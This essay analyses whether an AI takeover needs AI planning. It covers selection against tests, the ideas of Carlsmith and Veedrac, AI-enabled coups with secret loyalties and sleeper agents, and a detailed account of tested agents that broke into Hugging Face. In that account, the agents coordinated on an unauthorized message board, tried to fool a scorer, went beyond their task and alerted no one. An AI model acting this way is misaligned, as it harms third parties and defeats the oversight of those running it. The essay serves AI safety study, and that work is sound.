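In the earlier example of a takeover with 20 independent 50% steps, allowing up to five tries at each step raised the chance of completing the chain from about one in a million to about 53%. The agent fails at a step only if all five tries fail, so its chance of getting through the step is

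1 − 0.5⁵ = 31/32, or about 97%

Raising this to the 20th power gives the 53%. The agent is no more skilled than one that gets a single try at each step.

With no limit on tries, an agent that keeps its progress needs 40 tries on average to complete the chain. An agent that has to start over after every failure needs about 2.1 million. Natural selection and reinforcement learning can reach complicated results because they keep partial successes.

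The agent must also be able to tell when a step has worked. If it learns only at the end whether the whole chain was correct, repeating individual steps doesn't help.

A real takeover would probably include some steps that allow retries and some that don't. The table shows the chance of completing all 20 steps if some allow only one try and the others allow five.

| Steps that allow only one try | Chance of completing all 20 |
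|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

Accurate forecasts would help most with the steps that allow only one try. If forecasting raised the chance of success at each of five such steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the whole chain would rise from 2% to 37%.

### Which steps trial and error can find

Trial and error works best when a step brings immediate benefits and failure does little harm, because the agent quickly learns what works and survives to use what it learns. It works less well when a step involves a setback now for a later benefit, allows only one attempt, or faces opponents who adapt. Such steps seem to need forecasts, though there are exceptions in each case.

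Trial and error can find a step with a delayed reward if the agent reaches the reward often enough. One agent learned to accept an immediate loss to get a key that led to a treasure, but the treasure was only three actions away. If the only reward comes at the end of a 20-step chain with two options at each step, an agent choosing at random needs about a million attempts to reach it once. Training can begin to raise the value of the earlier steps only after that. The pricing programs missed a profitable plan in a market with only 225 situations, because individual price cuts looked bad and the programs had stopped experimenting.

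An agent that gets only one attempt at a step can't learn from its own failures at that step. It may still have practiced something similar, for instance in a simulation or against a smaller organization, or read about other people's failures. How much the practice helps depends on how closely it resembles the real step.

Opponents who adapt slowly may not be much of an obstacle. After Ofria changed his test, he didn't change it again until he noticed that copying rates were still rising, so the organisms had as many generations as they needed to evolve around the new version. But natural selection fails when the environment changes faster than selection can respond, as happened with birth control. Similarly, people who learned from each attempt by an AI system might change their defenses faster than the system could adapt.

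Whether a step allows retries also depends on what people notice. An agent guessing a password can make thousands of attempts if nobody reads the access logs, but perhaps only three if the account then locks. Developers can therefore make trial and error less effective by making failed attempts visible and responding to them quickly, even if they don't know whether their agents plan.

### Resources, concealment and the seizure of power

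Trial and error is largely enough to find ways of gaining resources. An agent that sells products or trades for a company gets results quickly, and a failed sale usually does little harm. Habits that bring in money or computing power could spread through training, or because companies whose agents have them outcompete the rest, without anyone forecasting a takeover. But selection keeps these habits only as long as they bring gains. It does not favor an agent that saves money for years in order to seize power eventually, unless saving also brings gains in the meantime.

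Concealment is a more mixed case. A developer who repeatedly tests models for some bad behavior, and retrains or discards the ones that show it, does something similar to what Ofria did. If the test stays the same and a failure leads only to that model being retrained or discarded, the process may select for models that behave badly only outside the test. This would require enough rounds and variation, and developers can test far fewer separate models than Ofria could test organisms. But reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts, so including the test in the training reward would create much more selection pressure of this kind.

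Hiding from people who are actively investigating is harder. Ofria's organisms evaded only the measurement that could get them deleted, and he discovered them by looking at the copying rate in the main population. An AI system whose concealment came from selection would likewise tend to evade the checks that had caught its predecessors but not new ones. Catching one copy could also lead people to inspect all the others, so the system may get few retries even when each check is easy to pass.

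The case for needing forecasts is strongest for a final seizure of power, which has all the features that make trial and error unreliable. It may bring no benefit until it is complete, people would probably respond to a visible failure by shutting systems down, and they would be trying to stop it while it was happening.

Even so, the action that lets AIs seize power might look ordinary beforehand. The program that deleted the answer files took one ordinary action, and afterward the test no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones. Among a great many AI agents that try things and keep what works, one could similarly disable a safeguard that kept the rest from taking control. This would have to succeed only once, and earlier failures might look like routine errors. But the agents would then have to keep control while people tried to stop them in ways that earlier selection had not prepared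 them for.

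## Planning by language-model agents, alone and in groups

A system that can forecast doesn't need earlier selection to prepare it for a new obstacle. Language models can forecast by writing. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a task and runs it in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as "open this file". Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes more reasoning and another command, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or uses up its budget.

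In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of many of these agents. One agent was more than 90% confident in its answer to its task, but had also prepared a trick that might fool the program that scored its work. It thought the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its submission. It removed the trick a few minutes before submitting its work.

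The agent compared forecasts for its two options, so the network and its text together were a planner for this decision, even if each sentence was only a learned response. For example, "Don't" is an easy word to predict after a sentence comparing a benefit of 5% with a risk of 20%.

Writing also lets a network work out more, because it does only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment but can store intermediate results in the text and build on them. Schultz and colleagues' model played board games better once it had learned to write out possible continuations. The text may not contain everything that affects a choice, though. When Fish and colleagues replaced their price-setting models' notes, prices changed, so the notes had some effect, but they may not have contained all the models' reasons.

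### A plan from a system that only answers questions

A language model can also write a planner. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the online writer Veedrac, describes an imaginary language model that its developer believes is harmless. The model only answers questions. It has no wants, no memory between answers and no information about its own situation, and it can't do more thinking about anything than a person could in about ten seconds.

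Suppose a developer asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model responds with a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model can give this answer without having paperclips as a goal, as long as it recognizes that such a program might work.

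The developer decides not to run the program, but Veedrac describes what could happen if it ran. It might crash, or order far too many paperclips. The program also calls on many copies of the model, and one of them might notice that they are badly coordinated and write code to fix this. The best-coordinated copies could then take over the work of the others, forming a huge system that pursues paperclips and kills everyone, although the original model had no such aim.

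The original model makes one modest forecast, that the program could produce paperclips, and Veedrac accepts that this involves a little consequentialism. The programs and the copies of the model make more ambitious plans later, so the takeover still involves a planner. But a developer could correctly conclude that a model had no lasting goals and made no long-term plans, and still create a planner by running the model's output.

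The least convincing part of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is how a crude script becomes a robust organization. Veedrac assumes that any sufficiently smart model would foresee program failures and handle them, even if it could think for only ten seconds at a time. A commenter also objected that the essay treats agency as independent of the power to optimize. If a model needs agent-like abilities to find such good answers, it was never as harmless as the developer thought.

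The main safeguard in the story is a person who reads the code before deciding whether to run it. Developers who run a model in a loop often do without this safeguard, because the surrounding software carries out the model's commands automatically.

### Remembered plans

An agent may not have to invent much of its plan, because language models learn from text that includes accounts of coups, military histories, management handbooks and novels in which AI takes over the world. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a skeptical essay about two common arguments for AI risk, suggests that agents built from language models may choose among human-like plans, because they have learned from so many human plans.

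An agent that recalls a plan may be relying on forecasting that somebody else did. For example, a general who explained why his army took the bridges first had presumably considered what would happen if it didn't. A chain of actions that no AI has carried out might therefore be a familiar plan with new details, which weakens the claim that only a system that forecasts could put the steps in the right order.

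But an old plan has to be adapted to new circumstances. Plotters who followed an account of a 1960s coup might seize the radio station even though most people now get their news by phone. To adapt the plan, they would have to work out why the original plotters seized the station and what would now serve the same purpose. Defenders can read the same histories. Novels are a worse guide than histories because a fictional takeover only has to seem plausible to readers and might not work in practice.

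### What it takes to seek a takeover

An agent that has a plan for a takeover won't necessarily act on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes being able to plan from having one's behavior driven by planning. A language model might write an excellent plan for a bank robbery in a film script without choosing its words by comparing their consequences. Even people who are good at planning do a great deal out of habit.

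Carlsmith counts an AI as seeking a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help to bring one about. His definition therefore includes forecasting, so it can't settle whether a takeover could happen without it. But his list of prerequisites shows how much a deliberate takeover would require besides the ability to plan and behavior driven by planning:

- The AI sticks to its plans, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.
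- The plans it considers include taking over.
- It cares about causing some outcome in the world.
- It cares about outcomes far enough in the future. If an AI has to fetch coffee within five minutes, a takeover that needs longer won't help.
- It prefers attempting a takeover to its other options.

The last item depends on a trade-off. Suppose the AI gives a value of *S* to a successful takeover, *F* to a failed one and *B* to the best peaceful alternative, and thinks an attempt would succeed with probability *p*. If it has no objection to the methods involved, it prefers to try when

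*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

If *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of success. If a successful takeover is worth only 70 to it, it needs about 86%. An aversion to lying or killing would raise the threshold further.

Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments about AI risk often assume a takeover attempt would almost certainly succeed, in which case it can look attractive even to an AI that would gain little from it. When success is less certain, the AI's other values matter much more. He adds that a takeover might begin with AI systems that seek only a little more freedom or a few more resources, though he expects them to aim directly at a takeover at some point.

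### Goals that end with the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines whether training would give an AI the kind of goal that could motivate a takeover. Its first example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If a researcher moves the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps. We can predict this better by treating the rat as trying to reach the lever than as repeating a movement. The essay predicts that future AI agents will pursue goals at least in this sense, and get around obstacles, because developers want agents that can do so.

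But the two arguments in the title need more than this. In one, an AI behaves well during training to protect a long-term goal that it will pursue later. In the other, an AI learns to value reward itself and takes over to get more reward. Both assume that the AI has the same preferences in every situation, that these preferences concern what happens after the current task, and that it plans to satisfy them.

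An assistant could plan very well without any such preferences. For one user, it might set reminders and rearrange appointments so that the user gets to a meeting next Thursday. For the next, it might investigate a scientific question. It would plan ahead in both tasks, but no goal would carry over from one to the other.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses this point against Gillen and Barnett's argument that powerful AI would be approximately consequentialist. According to the essay, they give reasons to believe the first of these claims, but an argument for a deliberate takeover needs the second:

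- for every task, there is an outcome that the AI pursues
- there is an outcome that the AI pursues in every task

The first doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that everyone has the same mother.

The essay considers an objection, drawn from Yudkowsky's remarks, that something in a capable AI must consistently select good actions, and that a consistent standard for selecting them might amount to a lasting goal. The essay replies that the standard could be to do what the user asks in a helpful and honest way. An AI could apply this standard in every task without wanting the world to end up in any particular state.

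Another objection is that even a temporary goal gives an AI a reason to preserve that goal. An AI that wants to get its user to a meeting is more likely to succeed if nobody changes its goal first. The essay accepts that this is a reason, but not that it is decisive. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but usually has stronger reasons not to.

One reader asked how long a task lasts, since an AI that can hack might be able to prolong its task indefinitely. The same reader imagined a typo in a prompt that turns one copy of an AI into a paperclip maximizer. This copy breaks into other computers and gives the same prompt to many copies of itself. The goal persists in the copied prompt, even though the network's weights contain no lasting goal.

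The essay's distinction gives a convincing reason not to infer a hidden lasting goal from flexible planning. It is less reassuring about takeovers in general, because a goal might only need to last as long as the takeover takes. Something would still have to keep control afterward, but an agent could leave other programs running to do that. The essay's author accepts that AI poses other risks that don't depend on lasting goals.

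### Success and failure in long tasks

Current agents can carry out long and difficult plans, at least when nobody tries to stop them. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had undergone a security review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one and use it.

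GPT-6.2 Astra, a model made by OpenAI, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

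Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model had no human help, but the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

Nobody had deliberately created a way in, so the model couldn't recall an intended solution, though it may have recalled many of the individual steps. It could also make mistakes without alerting anyone. The result is strong evidence that an agent can combine steps into a long chain that nobody has shown it, but we can't tell from it how much the agent relied on forecasting and how much on trying things until something worked.

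Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at failures instead. They wanted to know whether a model that fails tends to pursue the wrong thing consistently or to make different mistakes each time. If a model attempts the same task repeatedly, its average squared error is

bias² + variance

A model's bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and its variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 120 has a squared error of 400, all of it from bias. A model that answers 80 half the time and 120 half the time has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's incoherence.

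Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks and leading models they studied, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. The researchers therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against an AI meeting Carlsmith's requirement that it stick to its plans. But the measure compares separate attempts, and an agent could pursue a different unwanted goal very persistently in each one. Its errors would look incoherent even though it acted coherently within each attempt. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes agents of roughly this kind, whose goals depend on the situation. The more recent Zero Energy result also shows that an agent can complete a long task reliably if it has the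 chance to correct its mistakes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working separately on hacking exercises from a collection called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve secret data from a program using one particular flaw. They were told they would fail if they used any other approach. ExploitGym's creators estimate that for 30 to 40% of the programs, the intended flaw doesn't give access to the data, so many agents had an impossible task.

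OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. On July 8, one agent concluded that its exercise was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

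The agents quickly worked out how to produce the secret data for any exercise, and could have received full marks by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine a record of their work and fail them for getting the data in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* noted that the published version of ExploitGym includes such a check, so the mistake was reasonable.

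The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. Agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to reach private data, and hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

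Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
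| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason was the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

Most of the agents seem to have known that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

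### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the message board had a limited budget. When a new agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger budget, the first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The successor became the most important organizer of the attempts to fool the scorer. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Other agents took charge of particular projects or recruited volunteers.

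Some of the volunteers risked failing their own exercises. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so none could see how the scorer treated its submission and then try again. But the agents could arrange on the board for one of them to submit and the others to learn something from the result, which let the group make repeated attempts.

Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway. One agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget. It then weighed how much an experiment would help the others against its own poor chances, and decided to go ahead. The agent was again planning in written reasoning, but this time it considered benefits to the group.

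An agent that wanted only to pass its own exercise would have had little reason to do this. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some circumstances, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. If so, their goals still came from text, as *Two Tales of AI Takeover* would suggest, but other agents had written part of that text. The first agent's project continued after the handover, so a group of agents can pursue a goal for longer than any one of them exists, even if training has given none of them a lasting goal.

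Much of the organization looked like that of a human workplace. Agents named owners for shared files, set deadlines, put work on hold and asked for vetoes. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's private data vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

Some of these conventions may have come from training text. Two agents created personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. A reader discussing the investigation also noticed similarities to "The Terrarium", a story on the forum LessWrong in which agents use emotional language to press others with small budgets to sacrifice themselves. These similarities are weak evidence of imitation, because models that had never encountered the story could behave similarly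 in similar circumstances.

### Whether any agent foresaw the attack

The investigation found no agent that had planned the whole attack in advance. The first message on the board asked for help with one exercise. The agent that posted this message apparently didn't realize that it had started the board, because it wrote later that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. On July 9, the same agent became interested in a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone could get access. Another agent took up the search and succeeded the next day.

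The successor came closest to being a leader, but Hugging Face was not one of its priorities. After the attack began, it assigned some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the ExploitGym exercises, though it acknowledged there probably wasn't one. They found none, and the successor seems to have lost interest. Another agent, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had enough budget to help others. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often "lacked a clear story" for how the attack would help them.

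The agents made many forecasts, mostly about the next few steps. They read what others had discovered, estimated what they could do with it and posted their own results. More agents then took up the discoveries that looked useful and made further discoveries. In this respect the attack developed a little like something produced by trial and error, although forecasts guided many of the trials.

By the afternoon of July 11, however, the attack was a deliberate operation. Coordinators were giving agents separate parts of it, and the agents were trying to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems. No agent needed to foresee this on July 8, because the group could extend its plans as new opportunities appeared. A takeover could develop in the same way. Each stage might require agents that plan, but the agents in the first stage wouldn't need to be aiming for the last one.

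The agents may also have acted partly out of habit. OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so training may already have reinforced joining one. New arrivals often took on a share of the work without deliberating much about whether it would help with their own exercise. The investigation did not cover how training had led to this behavior.

Forecasting didn't make the agents especially successful either. They were wrong about the scorer, and by July 13 they hadn't found a general way to fool it. They also tried to predict when their computing environments would restart. After two large waves of restarts, one agent warned others to hurry because another wave was coming, but it didn't arrive when the agent had predicted.

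The evidence has important gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of word fragments long. The same model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't run the research model and could study only the period up to July 13. Readers discussing the investigation also criticized OpenAI's power to remove material from the report. An agent could have planned further ahead without writing the plan down, or in a message that nobody noticed.

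The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face was able to shut them out. A large share of them stopped running at the same time early on July 12, including all 11 that the investigators' AI agents had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents stopped them. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. A takeover would have to survive interruptions like these. The agents had made some progress toward that, because a later group found the old messages and adopted a method the first group had developed for proving who had sent a message.

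The incident also shows why a developer might miss a plan that agents have written down. One commenter worried that no single transcript would reveal harmful coordination, even if a monitoring system read all of them. Another guessed that current models are not close to devising complicated schemes without writing out their reasoning. If both are right, people could read the planning but might have to combine messages from hundreds of agents to recognize it.

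## Takeovers in which people do the planning

If people do the planning, the AI systems' messages may not contain a plan. A general who wanted to seize power could work out when to act and how the public would react, then order a fleet of drones to surround the parliament. The drones would supply labor, skill and obedience. They would have to navigate and avoid collisions, but none of them would need to predict how surrounding the parliament would affect the country.

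Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses this danger in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The interview is about *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

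Their list of abilities includes strategic planning, so the AI in many of their scenarios would plan. Some parts of the scenarios depend on the AI's planning much more than others.

### Why seizing power has needed many people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak plans or do the job badly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end the dependence.

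Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, independently of the others. All 20 will obey only about 1% of the time. If the order goes to 20 copies of one AI model instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey could be close to 80%. Real officers aren't independent either, because they watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win. But a plotter can test an AI model in private and retrain it until it obeys, which is hard to do with officers.

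Plotters have sometimes carried out coups with only a few battalions, when they could keep other forces from intervening, so control of a fraction of an army's robots might also be enough for a coup.

AI labor could matter even more after a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience work because rulers depend on people's work and cooperation. A ruler with enough AI workers could ignore a strike and even replace the people who had supported the coup. Trial and error seems poorly suited to keeping control against resistance, but in this case a person would do the planning.

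### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

The most direct danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Armies might be cautious about replacing soldiers with robots, but competition with other countries could push them to do so without adequate safeguards. A head of state could then press for the robots to put the leader's orders above the law. AI systems in the civil service could also help a leader watch, censor and target opponents. Systems in these roles have to be competent and obedient, but they don't have to predict the consequences of following orders.

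The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most employees with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Eventually an army might deploy drones with the same loyalty, without anyone but the company's head knowing. Researchers have already trained demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide some behavior until a particular condition is met.

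The amount of forecasting an AI with a secret loyalty needs depends on its task. A drone could switch sides as a learned response to a code phrase, much as Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. A system that found its own opportunities to help its owner without arousing suspicion would probably have to predict people's reactions.

A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Few organizations can afford to build it, and one that used AI to speed up its research could get far ahead of the rest. Its leaders might keep the best models to themselves on security grounds. They could use the models to hack into an army's robots, find weaknesses in a constitution, or design weapons without hiring engineers who might report them. Forecasting by AI matters most here, because a good strategic adviser has to predict the results of different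 strategies.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these dangers in a fictional story set in 2030. The US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a national project to develop superintelligent AI. Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then begins to worry that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside tests don't detect the loyalty, and the army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks with it built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

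Reeves gives the orders, but the adviser comes up with the idea that makes the coup possible. Even if Reeves had thought of it himself, his AI systems would have had to hide the loyalty from expert testers. They could do this by predicting what the testers would try, or by running their own tests and adjusting the models until they passed. The second method is trial and error, so it might need little forecasting, but it works only if the practice tests resemble the real ones.

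### Safeguards against coups

The proposed safeguards would make it harder for a small group to control powerful AI without others noticing. Auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, developers would disclose what their models can do, and monitoring would flag suspicious activity. Strong security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want these safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They think even powerful people have reason to support the safeguards now, while nobody knows who might be able to seize power.

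The paper acknowledges that a leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but predicts that some would be beyond any one person's reach, such as government oversight and terms of use enforced by software. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says it is unclear whether the problem can be solved. It also warns that badly executed plans to address it could backfire. For example, a government that feared a coup by an AI company might put its own allies in charge of the company, which would concentrate power further.

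Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup, as they already train them to refuse to help make bombs. This would restore something like a soldier's ability to disobey. But an AI that resists orders because of its own values could be hard to correct if those values turned out to be wrong.

An AI system also needs some foresight to refuse to help with a coup. A plotter could divide the coup into tasks that look harmless, such as moving vehicles to a depot or changing who can log in to a radio network. A system that can't predict what its task will contribute to has no grounds for refusing it. When people do the planning, AI systems that don't forecast may therefore be more dangerous than ones that do.

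### Capability and planning in different places

Carlsmith's work on AI risk focuses on systems that combine advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness (a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power would achieve). But a catastrophe could also happen if the AI had only the capability and a person supplied the planning and strategic awareness.

In the usual story of the paperclip maximizer, the AI works out on its own that it should take power from people. Suppose instead that the AI is extremely good at engineering, hacking and persuasion but has no strategy. Someone who wants power writes step-by-step plans for it, steps in when a decision calls for judgment, hides what the AI is doing and runs more copies of it as the plan succeeds. Everyone except that person could end up as powerless as in the original story.

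The computer worm Stuxnet is a small, real example of this division of work. It sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, but people had spent years planning the attack and had gathered the intelligence it required.

Institutional failure, like malice, could contribute to a takeover, for instance if a government gave a capable system too much authority or ignored warnings that an official was misusing it. Such a failure makes somebody's plan easier to carry out but doesn't supply one. If nobody has a plan, nobody intends the outcome, and it needs a different explanation.

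People who worry about this kind of takeover sometimes argue that it could happen early, because AI might become superhuman at many tasks before it could plan. That order now looks less likely, since current agents can already complete long hacking operations on their own. The argument still applies to systems that plan well but don't have the goal of gaining power, because a person can give them that goal.

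People's limited time is a more serious difficulty. Someone who made one decision a minute for 16 hours a day would make 960 a day, so making one decision for each of a million AI systems would take almost three years. The leader would have to leave most decisions to other people, to rules and learned responses, or to AI systems that plan.

Other people might refuse to help, which is the problem AI labor was supposed to remove. Rules and learned responses would work best against predictable opponents. AI planners would avoid both problems, but then AI would be doing much of the forecasting. A takeover by a handful of people therefore seems much harder if their AI systems can't plan. A leader with a large, willing army would depend less on AI planning, but might also be able to seize power without AI.

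### More harm without new methods

Criminals and governments already use AI to pursue their own aims. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". This software, originally made to test defenses, runs AI agents that look for weaknesses and exploit them.

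Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the centre found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and that the agents' tools provided no abilities a typical attacker lacked. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They could find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

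Harm can grow a great deal this way without any new kinds of action. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand attempts will produce one break-in on average, and 100,000 will produce a hundred. However, the finding is only about whether the actions are new, and the agents may well predict the results of their next few steps. People still choose what the attacks are for. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase the actors' speed, scale and efficiency.

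These attacks fall far short of disempowering humanity. They come from many groups with different aims, they are easy to detect, and the centre believes that established good practice could prevent nearly all of those it has seen. Attacking many organizations helps most when the attacker doesn't need a particular victim. If 1% of organizations have an exploitable weakness, trying 10,000 of them will yield about 100 victims. But the chance that a particular organization is among them is still only 1%, and someone planning a coup needs particular targets, such as an army's command network.

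The centre has since become more concerned about what AI can do. On December 1, it called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Attackers who could reliably break into well-defended networks of their choice would have more of what a coup requires, though they would still have to turn access into lasting control.

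### Some planner or an AI planner

Someone who thinks that a takeover requires forecasting could object that human-led coups change the subject. The forecasting still happens, only in people.

This is a good defense of the claim that a takeover needs *some* planner. Examples in which people plan can't refute that claim, and coups fit it well, since plotters have to predict who will resist them. But the stronger claim that a takeover needs an *AI* planner doesn't follow. The argument from long chains of novel actions gives reasons to expect that someone or something will forecast consequences, but none of its premises implies that an AI will do so.

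If a takeover required an AI planner, a model that never forecasts anything couldn't carry one out. But if a person can do the planning, a developer who has shown that a model never forecasts still has to ask who can give it orders and what they might use it for.

A better objection is that a coup leaves a person rather than AI systems in control, so most of the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* are not AI takeovers. People outside the ruling group could still lose about as much as in an AI takeover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario without a coup, in which elections continue and people get richer while a handful of oligarchs make the important political decisions.

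Control could also pass from a ruler to AI systems without any AI planning it. Suppose a ruler orders an army of robots to enforce certain laws forever and accept no other commander, then dies. If nobody could override the robots, AI systems would have lasting control over people against their wishes, even though the robots were only following orders.

The robots would then have to withstand people looking for weaknesses in them, with no person to plan the robots' response. OpenAI Five needed more training whenever the rules of its game changed, and a regime that relied on learned responses might be just as slow to adapt. The regime could last if the ruler had already left the opposition with very few resources. Otherwise, it would be much more likely to last if some of its AI systems could plan. An AI takeover without an AI planner is therefore possible in principle, but it would depend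 on unusually thorough preparation by people.

### Plans that people can't check

People could also carry out a plan that an AI wrote, in which case the forecasts come from the AI even if people take every action. Whether the people are really in charge depends on how well they can check the plan. Plotters can see whether the robots have reached the palace, but it is much harder to tell whether a change to the robots' software will let the AI ignore the plotters a year later.

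Finnveden argues that plotters would have particular trouble controlling their AI. They have to trust it to seize power for them, and they can't easily use people to keep it in check, because most people would oppose the coup. A government preparing an ordinary policy can show an AI's proposal to hundreds of officials, but plotters who did this would risk being exposed. They could ask another AI to review the plan, but this helps only if the reviewer is competent and doesn't share any hidden loyalty the first AI has.

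The AI that wrote the plan might not have been seeking power. It might have recommended AI systems for every important post because they are reliable. It could have correctly predicted that this would help the coup succeed without estimating who would be in control ten years later, and so without forecasting an AI takeover.

Finnveden uses the plotters' weak position to answer some critics of efforts to prevent coups, who suggest that a coup could make an AI takeover less likely by ending the race to build advanced AI. Suppose a coup would rule out an AI takeover but destroy a tenth of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy all of it. The expected loss would then be smaller with a coup if the chance of an AI takeover without one was above 10%.

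Finnveden replies that a coup would give misaligned AI systems (those whose aims conflict with people's) an easy opportunity to seize power for themselves. If the systems handed power to the plotters instead, they were probably well aligned, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. He concludes that, in most cases where a coup succeeded, nobody would have taken over otherwise. He agrees that anyone proposing a safeguard against coups should consider how it affects the risk of an AI takeover.

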